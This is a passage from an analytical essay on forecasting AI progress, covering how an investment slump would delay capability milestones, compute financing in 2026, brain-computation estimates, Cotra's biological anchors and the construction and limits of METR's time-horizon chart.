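The four months turn out not to matter. With a seven-month doubling time the slump costs 1.7 doublings of seven months each, which is a year again. The delay is the length of the slump multiplied by the share of growth lost. What happens afterwards makes a much bigger difference:

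| Growth of time horizons | A milestone due in 1 year arrives after | Due in 2 years | Due in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves for two years, then normal | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Stops for two years, then normal | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| Halves for good | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Halves for two years, then 50% faster for two years | 2 years | 2.7 years | 5 years |

Nobody could tell the first, third and fourth rows apart during the first two years, although their dates for a milestone that was originally five years away differ by up to five years.

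How bad would a slump have to be to halve the growth of compute? Less bad than one might think. By Epoch AI's estimates the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the stock has just tripled, the past year's purchases make up two thirds of it. The same money buys 30% more computing power the next year, and another 30% more the year after. Assuming that nobody scraps old chips, this gives:

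| Yearly spending on AI chips, for two years | Growth of the stock over two years | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising fast enough to triple the stock each year | 9-fold | none |
| Stays level | 3-fold | 1 year |
| Halves at once and stays there | 2-fold | 1.4 years |
| Stops | none | 2 years |

Two years without a rise in spending are enough to cause the delay in the worked example, even without a crash. Halving the spending adds only five more months, because the chips already installed keep working and the new ones are better.

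The delays in the table assume that the stock triples again in the year after the slump. After two years of flat spending, that would take about four times the previous year's spending. If spending only returns to its old growth rate from that lower level, the delay grows to about a year and a half.

### Catching up after a pause

Those figures also assume that a fall in funding would reduce the chips available to leading developers by the same proportion. There are good reasons to expect a smaller reduction.

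A stock market crash need not cut investment much. The hyperscalers, giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, earn most of their money from businesses that existed before the AI boom, and can keep building while their share prices fall. Unmet demand for compute also means that other buyers would take up the first cancelled orders. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the hyperscalers expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year. The hourly price of using a graphics processor rose about 30% in the early months of 2026.

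Leading developers could also take over chips that other firms no longer wanted. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power between them, and OpenAI alone probably used 10% to 15%. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had built for itself, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. In a slump, a developer that still had money could get such capacity for less, and its computing power could keep growing for a year or two while the world's total hardly grew.

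Another argument is that researchers keep finding better algorithms during a pause, which lets AI catch up afterwards. Whitfill and colleagues' second equation allows a rough check of this. It implies that the quality of algorithms depends on all the experimental compute used to date. If λ is 1, for simplicity, and training and experimental compute have both been quadrupling every year but then stay level for two years, algorithms still improve about 3.5-fold during the freeze, compared with 14-fold if growth had continued. AI is therefore about 18 months behind its old path when the freeze ends, rather than 24.

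The advantage does not last. Two years after growth resumes, developers have 16 times as much compute and can repeat all the experiments from the pause in about six weeks, so they would soon have found the same ideas anyway. By then the delay is back above 23 months.

In this model, better algorithms reduce the effect of a pause while it lasts but do little to reduce the delay to distant milestones. Progress fully returns to its old path only if compute does too, so investors must eventually make all the purchases they skipped. Better chips would help, since a dollar spent after a two-year pause buys perhaps 70% more compute than before it, but that covers only a small part of the gap when compute would otherwise have grown 9-fold or 16-fold. After the 2001 slump, chip sales took three years just to regain their old peak.

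### Growing budgets and longer lead times

Rising budgets account for about three quarters of the recent growth in training compute. If budgets stopped rising, AI progress would slow sharply, but the price-performance chart would hardly change.

Large budgets are also slow to turn into working machines. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model:

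| A developer's investment in compute | What limits it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

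Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times more money in one step. They raise spending in stages and wait to see what each stage earns, so longer lead times delay the next increase. When Edelman and Ho's article appeared, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay it to about 2035.

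Events have so far gone against them. OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The article acknowledges that its estimate of the effect may be too high, and mentions that xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. However, nobody has built an advanced chip factory that quickly.

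Data centres under construction and chips on order would keep adding computing power for a year or more after investors lost interest, so a short slump could end before AI developers noticed any shortage. But if the slump led a chipmaker to cancel a factory, the shortage would come four or five years later, perhaps in the middle of the next boom.

Compute growth may slow even without a funding slump. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require total AI investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A slump that began after such a slowdown would add less delay, because compute would already be growing more slowly.

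### The money in late 2026

There was little sign of a slump by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over a year, and reports that the computing power of the AI chips shipped by Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

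AI developers plan to spend far more on chips and data centres than they currently earn in profit, so they depend on outside funding. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced how Anthropic raised it. The company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was running below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion. About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. A further $15.2 billion finances five data centres, which Anthropic will use through a firm called Fluidstack.

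Companies that profit from the project carry part of the risk. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on most of the chip debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Google gives similar support if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest portion that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that is backed only by Anthropic's promise to pay and would be repaid last. The study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute.

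That conclusion is fair for a boom but is weaker evidence about a slump, because the protections would come under strain at the same time. If demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to miss its payments, the resale value of its chips would fall too, and Broadcom would have to pay just as its own AI sales were shrinking. Lenders would presumably notice, and new loans would become more expensive or unavailable.

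The cash-rich companies also have less spare cash than a few years ago. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow or run down their savings to keep building, and a stock market crash makes borrowing harder.

Forecasts for the rest of the decade are more worrying. JP Morgan, quoted by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, estimated that the hyperscalers' own cash and the market for high-grade bonds could probably cover the roughly $700 billion that data centres will need in 2026. It put the need in 2030 at more than $1.4 trillion, which is more than those markets can currently supply. The Information already describes capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing power. The rise in chip rental prices is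 evidence against this for 2026, since a shortage of money alone would not push them up.

Lenders and suppliers are still planning for much more growth. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first deal in a programme that should support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for leading AI developers through 2028. Developers may be able to afford that much computing if their sales keep growing at this pace. But Anthropic has committed to five years of lease payments on its chips, which it would owe even if its sales stopped growing.

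AI data centres have made memory chips scarce, and this is the clearest physical shortage. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Lower orders would bring memory prices down, as they did in 2001, which would reduce the effect of a mild slump.

### Will cheaper computation bring in more money?

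Continued funding ultimately depends on what customers will pay. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the Australian economist John Quiggin asked how strongly demand for computation responds to its price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If demand has a constant elasticity ε, total spending changes in proportion to price^(1−ε). If the price falls by 90% and the elasticity is 0.5, customers use about three times as much computation but spend about two thirds less on it. With an elasticity of 1, they use ten times as much and spend the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use about 32 times as much and spend about three times as much.

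Computing's share of the economy therefore shrinks if the elasticity stays below one and grows if it stays above. In *Singularity draft review*, John Q (2005) called the steady growth of the preceding decades a "knife-edge" between the two. He thought the elasticity was slightly above one, and he also gave a reason it might stay near one. In some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so cheaper computation keeps being used up without changing very much.

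In the autumn of 2026, Quiggin reposted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, as something 20 years away. A month later, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) described two possible futures. In one, superintelligent agents arrive and AI takes over the economy. In the other, AI transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leaves most others much as they were. Society would still benefit greatly, but investors would lose most of their money and the data-centre boom would "come to a shuddering halt". Quiggin found the second future "a bit more plausible", citing a chart by Paul Kedrosky in which spending on AI text has levelled off, but added that nobody can tell for sure.

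Sales figures up to the summer suggest the opposite. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023 while total spending on language models had risen. You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the twelve months to August 2026. Demand looks very elastic, but the models also improved enormously over those years, and customers will spend more on a better product even if its price doesn't fall. The figures combine the two effects, and only the effect of price is certain to continue if progress slows.

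An elasticity just above one would not be enough to save the investors. The hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If token prices fall 90% over three years, they more than halve each year. If cheaper tokens were the only source of new sales, revenue would match that 70% growth only with an elasticity of about 1.7. At 1.1, it would grow about 8% a year. This supports John Q's argument in *AI Electricity use* (June 2026) that demand can grow at high but plausible rates and still fall far short of the "staggering" growth that AI companies' valuations require.

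### A slump as a cause and as evidence

In Quiggin's second future, a slump happens because AI has turned out to be less widely useful than investors hoped. Forecasters should then move back their dates for AI progress, both because less money means less compute and because the slump is new evidence of AI's limits.

An invented example shows how different these two adjustments can be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI is on course to reach some milestone in 4 years and a 30% chance that current methods will disappoint and it will take 15, for an average of 7.3 years. Suppose also that a crash has a 20% chance of happening if AI is on course and a 60% chance if it is not. If a crash comes, the probability of disappointment rises from 30% to 56%, and the average wait rises to 10.2 years. This adds almost three years to the forecast before counting any effect of the crash on funding,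 which by the earlier estimates might add one or two more.

A crash caused by a jump in interest rates, or by a war that closes chip factories, is about equally likely whether or not AI progress disappoints. The probability of disappointment therefore stays at 30%, and the only delay comes from lost funding. A crash can also come from price competition, which has little to do with AI's abilities. If competitors sell equally good models for almost nothing, AI companies may fail to make a profit even as AI transforms the economy.

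The abilities of new models released during the slump would help tell these cases apart. If time horizons kept lengthening at the rate expected from the remaining compute, the lack of money caused the slowdown, and progress should speed up again when investors return. If the horizons lengthened much more slowly, new funding would not restore the old trend.

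## Can computing power per dollar date human-level AI?

Kurzweil used the chart to predict human-level AI in 2029. He found the year in which $1,000 would buy as many calculations per second as he thinks a human brain performs, then added a few years for the software. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used much the same method earlier. The predicted date depends on the chosen budget as well as on the trend line and the estimate for the brain.

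### How much computation is a brain worth?

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 10^14 instructions per second.

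The last step is the weak one, because he scaled by volume. By his own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neurons would have given 10^12.

Moravec supported his estimate with a comparison from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison is only a loose check.

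Kurzweil uses two figures. The lower, 10^16, is his estimate for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does without copying its cells. The higher is for a simulation that includes the important details of every neuron and connection, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* shows the multiplication:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations per signal = 10^19

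He used the lower figure to set his dates.

The most thorough estimate came later. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy and compared four methods:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
- scaling up from a part that engineers can already imitate, as Moravec did
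- working out the most computation that physics allows on the brain's energy supply
- inferring computation from how much information moves around inside the brain

Carlsmith trusted the first method most. It starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse passes a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 calculations, the total is roughly 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^19 is so much higher largely because he assumed 100 signals a second and 1,000 calculations for each.

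Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10^21. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, since it may not be typical of the brain. He also warned that the science is "very far from settled", and that the experts he found may have leaned towards low numbers.

### Six years for every factor of ten

The line on Jurvetson's chart rises 0.164 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten about every six years. At that rate, it takes about 24 years to cross Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, which spans four factors of ten. The third column below is based on a line with the same slope, extended in both directions from the best chip of 2023 on Kurzweil's chart, which delivers 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000. The last column uses the curve Kurzweil published in 2005.

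| Calculations per second | Source of the figure | $1,000 buys it in (steady growth) | $1,000 buys it in (Kurzweil's 2005 curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end | 2016 | 2013 |
| 10^14 | Moravec | 2022 | 2017 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2028 | 2020 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, functional simulation | 2034 | 2023 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end | 2040 | 2026 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, neuron-level detail | 2053 | 2032 |
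| 10^21 | Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 2065 | 2037 |

Kurzweil's curve greatly understates how much the date depends on the choice of threshold. His two brain estimates are less than nine years apart on the curve, because it keeps getting steeper, but 18 years apart at the steady rate. A reader who saw only the curve could reasonably conclude that the details of neurons hardly matter to the date.

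The assumed budget matters just as much. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what one person can do. AI research, he wrote, "must wait for the power to become more affordable". But a buyer with $1 billion gets a million times as much computation as a buyer with $1,000, who would have to wait 37 years to get the same amount. If somebody has a reason to spend the billion, a date calculated for the $1,000 machine is of little use in predicting when the technology will arrive.

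Both kinds of machine have now passed some of these thresholds. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10^17 calculations per second, above Carlsmith's whole range and 40 times Kurzweil's lower figure, but nobody could make it think like a person. Moravec correctly forecast that a $1,000 machine would reach 10^14 calculations per second in the 2020s. One did by 2023, but it did not match a human brain either.

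One reason may be memory. Moravec estimated that the brain stores about 100 terabytes, and he expected computers to have roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second, as they always had. Google's TPU v5e, the 2023 chip on Kurzweil's chart, has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less than Moravec's estimate for the brain. The more important reason is that nobody had the right software for such a machine, and producing that software takes far more computation than running it.

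### From running a brain to training one

In Carlsmith's example from image recognition, a network called ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 calculations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. A forecast based on the cost of running a brain-sized program leaves out the computation needed to train it.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecast around it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would transform the economy (TAI stands for transformative AI). She estimated the training compute as

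training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of calculations the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra estimated F at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she judged 2020 designs somewhat less efficient than nature's. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Her central estimate was 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the size of the model.

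Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was H, the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A second or so may be enough for predicting the next word, while running a company might require years. She considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

These numbers imply that the AI would learn very slowly. The typical figure for a short horizon is 10^32 calculations. At 10^16 calculations per subjective second, that is 300 million years of experience, while a person becomes a competent adult in about 30 years.

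Cotra used this family of estimates alongside three others, based on a human childhood, the size of the genome and the whole of evolution. The table uses the medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary of her work. The last two columns start from the roughly 10^23 calculations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, and assume constant growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

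| Biological anchor | Training compute needed, with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Reached at 3.6-fold growth a year | Reached at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in one human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Parameters as few as bytes in the genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
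| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All computation in evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Cotra's dates were later than those in the 3.6-fold column because she assumed that hardware prices would eventually level off and that spending would be capped at 1% of the largest country's economy. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and the model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

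Six years later, the forecast's structure has held up much better than its date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes how John Crox checked Cotra's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 update, against Epoch AI's data and AI companies' plans. Cotra and Davidson had both come close on spending and the price of computation. The large error was in algorithms. Cotra assumed their efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but it actually grew about 200% a year, which compounds over six years to a 730-fold gain instead of a 5-fold one.

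Cotra's figure came mainly from a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on harder problems that researchers could not optimise directly. But later research found the fastest gains on the hardest tasks, where the easy improvements were not yet used up. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

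Effective compute has therefore grown about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030.

Biological anchors are less sensitive to the brain estimate than Kurzweil's method is. A tenfold error in the required computation shifts the date by six years on the price-performance chart, but by less than two years if computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected, and by about one year at the actual rate of 10.7-fold. The growth rate matters more, since using the actual rate instead of Cotra's brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten years. The faster growth depends on budgets that may not keep rising through the 2030s.

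This also answers part of a criticism by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that Cotra's model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Cheaper hardware turned out to be a small part of the growth. But Nostalgebraist had also noticed that the estimate for algorithms, which is where the forecast failed, had little evidence behind it.

Cotra has since revised her views repeatedly. By 2022 her median estimate was 2040. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the coming year, and by March her software engineering forecasts looked "much too conservative" to her (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

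### Does software follow the hardware?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against inferring human-level AI from hardware progress in a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their case. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and they saw three ways to get that software. Scientists could understand the brain in detail, they could copy a brain without fully understanding it, or programmers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

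Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Neuroscience had advanced through irregular discoveries, such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, not on an exponential schedule. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because even a perfect scan is useless without a model of how the scanned parts behave. They thought AI research faced the same brake. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly accused Kurzweil of confusing data about the brain, which may grow exponentially, with insight, which does not.

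Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which has a long chapter on software. He argued that algorithms, like hardware, improve quickly. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times as fast at solving a standard production-planning problem. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that specifies it compresses to only about 50 million bytes, so most of the brain's detail must come from repeated patterns and learning.

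Neither argument could settle the question in 2011. One planning problem is weak evidence about intelligence in general, and a brain can be hard to understand even if the genome that builds it is short. AI Impacts makes a similar complaint about Allen and Greaves, who gave no measure of how fast understanding was growing or how much of it AI required. Without such measures, readers can't tell whether progress was merely slow or too slow to meet the 2045 date.

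Events have since supported parts of both cases. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware would not be enough, as Fugaku's unused potential showed. But they were wrong that better software would require understanding intelligence first. Developers took their third route, building from scratch, and got past the complexity brake by training large networks on huge amounts of text. This produced abilities that nobody knew how to program by hand. Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software "you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". More computing power therefore did lead to better software, a link Allen and Greaves had denied.

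Kurzweil was right about that link but expected a different route. His 2005 book assumed that the resolution of brain scans would keep improving exponentially, eventually with tiny robots imaging the brain from inside. It also assumed working models of the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. Such scans have contributed little to today's language models.

Moravec came closest when he described in 1998 how big computers "at the factory" would train programs under human supervision, and how their owners would then copy the results into large numbers of cheaper machines. He thought the factory computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots. But he missed the effect on budgets. A company that can sell copies of one trained model to millions of customers has a strong reason to train it on a machine far more expensive than the $20 million supercomputer he thought nobody would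 spare.

### Judging the 2029 forecast

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would reach human level and show it by passing the Turing test, in which judges question a computer and several people through text and try to identify the computer. Letters from Prometheus notes that he set detailed rules for the test in 2002, for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Each judge questions each candidate for two hours, which is much harder for the machine than the few minutes of chat in most informal versions.

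Few experts took the date seriously at the time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Kurzweil's 2005 book with *The Singularity Is Far*, in which he treats superintelligent AI as something that might exist in a century. In the *New York Times*, Markoff (2016) reported that most AI researchers still discounted an "intelligence explosion", which is a stronger claim than human-level AI. Even Cotra, who took computing trends more seriously than almost anyone, put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at about one in twelve.

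The deadline is still three years away, but the forecast already looks far better than those judgements. AI now does much of the programming at the companies that build it and has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though it still makes mistakes that few people would. Serious forecasters now expect comparable milestones near or before Kurzweil's date. One such milestone is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier again.

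Someone who knew only the chart could have predicted with some confidence that AI would become much more capable in the first half of this century. Kurzweil and Moravec held that AI was limited mainly by a lack of computing power, at a time when many researchers expected progress to come from better theories of intelligence. They were largely right, and AI could not have progressed as it did without cheap hardware. At the chart's average rate, a dollar buys about 27,000 times as much computation in 2026 as in 1999. A training run that costs $1 billion today would have cost $27 trillion then, more than the US economy produced in a year.

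The chart deserves much less credit for the year. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by 2030. He placed human-level machines 40 years away, in 2028. By 1998 he had raised the brain estimate tenfold but moved his hardware date slightly earlier, to the 2020s. Kurzweil's threshold was a hundred times higher again, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. On a line of constant slope, a threshold a thousand times higher would be reached 18 years later. The dates stayed close only because each new forecast used a steeper line.

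Kurzweil's trend line was too steep, as his missed hardware forecast for 2023 showed. He expects human-level AI about six years after the hardware. If growth is steady, the hardware will arrive around 2034, so his reasoning puts human-level AI around 2040, though he still predicts 2029.

The steady line reaches 10^14 in 2022, Carlsmith's 10^15 in 2028 and 10^17 in 2040. A defender could argue that Kurzweil only set the threshold too high, since 2028 is almost exactly on his schedule, but the chart gives no reason to choose 10^15 over the other thresholds. AI developers also did not wait for a $1,000 machine. If Kurzweil's date turns out to be right, it will be because they spent far more money than his method assumed and found better algorithms, which together made up for hardware that improved more slowly than he predicted.

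## What do the charts of AI ability show?

Charts of AI ability reflect bigger budgets and better algorithms, which charts of computation per dollar leave out. The best known is METR's chart of time horizons. It gives more direct evidence than Kurzweil's chart about when AI might reach a given ability, but its vertical axis is much harder to interpret.

### How METR builds the chart

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on a set of tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. The current set, described in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. Typical tasks include writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. A program scores each answer.

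METR usually has about four timed attempts at each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model then tries the tasks, usually several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

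ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A more able model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% success the left side is 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). For an invented model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives:

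| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

An employer who needs 99% reliability could trust a model with a two-hour horizon to do less than a minute's work, if the curve holds at that level of reliability. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do two-hour jobs unsupervised.

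Finally, METR plots each record-setting model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The points fall close to the line, and this is an empirical finding, not a product of the method, because METR does not use release dates to estimate the success curves.

### Seven months, four months or three

The original chart of March 2025 showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 of the models again. The last column below extends each of the new trends from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes when Anthropic released it in November 2025, to tasks that take a person a working month of 167 hours:

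| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | One-month tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year changes the forecast date by 17 months. A forecaster who uses only data from 2024 onward captures the recent speed-up, but has few models to work with and may mistake a lucky run of releases for a trend.

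The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the trend. With the new set, METR's estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The models were the same, but lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

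Errors in the human times affect the trend's doubling time much less than they affect the horizons themselves. METR treats these times as exact, although they come from a handful of attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

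If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, the whole trend line shifts but its slope stays the same. At 131 days per doubling, that changes the date of any milestone by about five months. The slope would be wrong only if the errors grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen if METR's better engineers did the harder tasks. Their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

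### Running out of tasks

The chart's more urgent problem in 2026 was that the best models could do nearly all the tasks it was based on. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, which is about 16 months of progress at the post-2023 rate.

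To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. The enlarged set has 31 longer tasks, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the others. The data are therefore weakest at the top of the chart, the part that matters most for a forecast.

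Longer tasks are slow to make. Four timed attempts at a one-month task take four months of expert labour, so thirty such tasks would take ten years. By the time METR had hired the experts and collected the results, the models' time horizons might have doubled again. Longer projects also tend to be more open-ended, so a program can't easily score them. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that anyone can extend the method much beyond 30 hours. METR added the last point to the old chart, for Claude Mythos, in May 2026.

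METR published its next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the team added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

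Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and so works best where a computer can check them. A computer can check code and mathematics, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. A chart made of checkable tasks therefore shows progress in the areas where AI improves fastest. Extrapolating from it to all of AI research assumes that AI's judgement will catch up with its skill at checkable tasks.

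### Has progress accelerated?

The choice of start date can make growth in a noisy record look faster, so a fall in doubling time from seven months to four or three suggests acceleration but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to past dates and measured how far each one missed over the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

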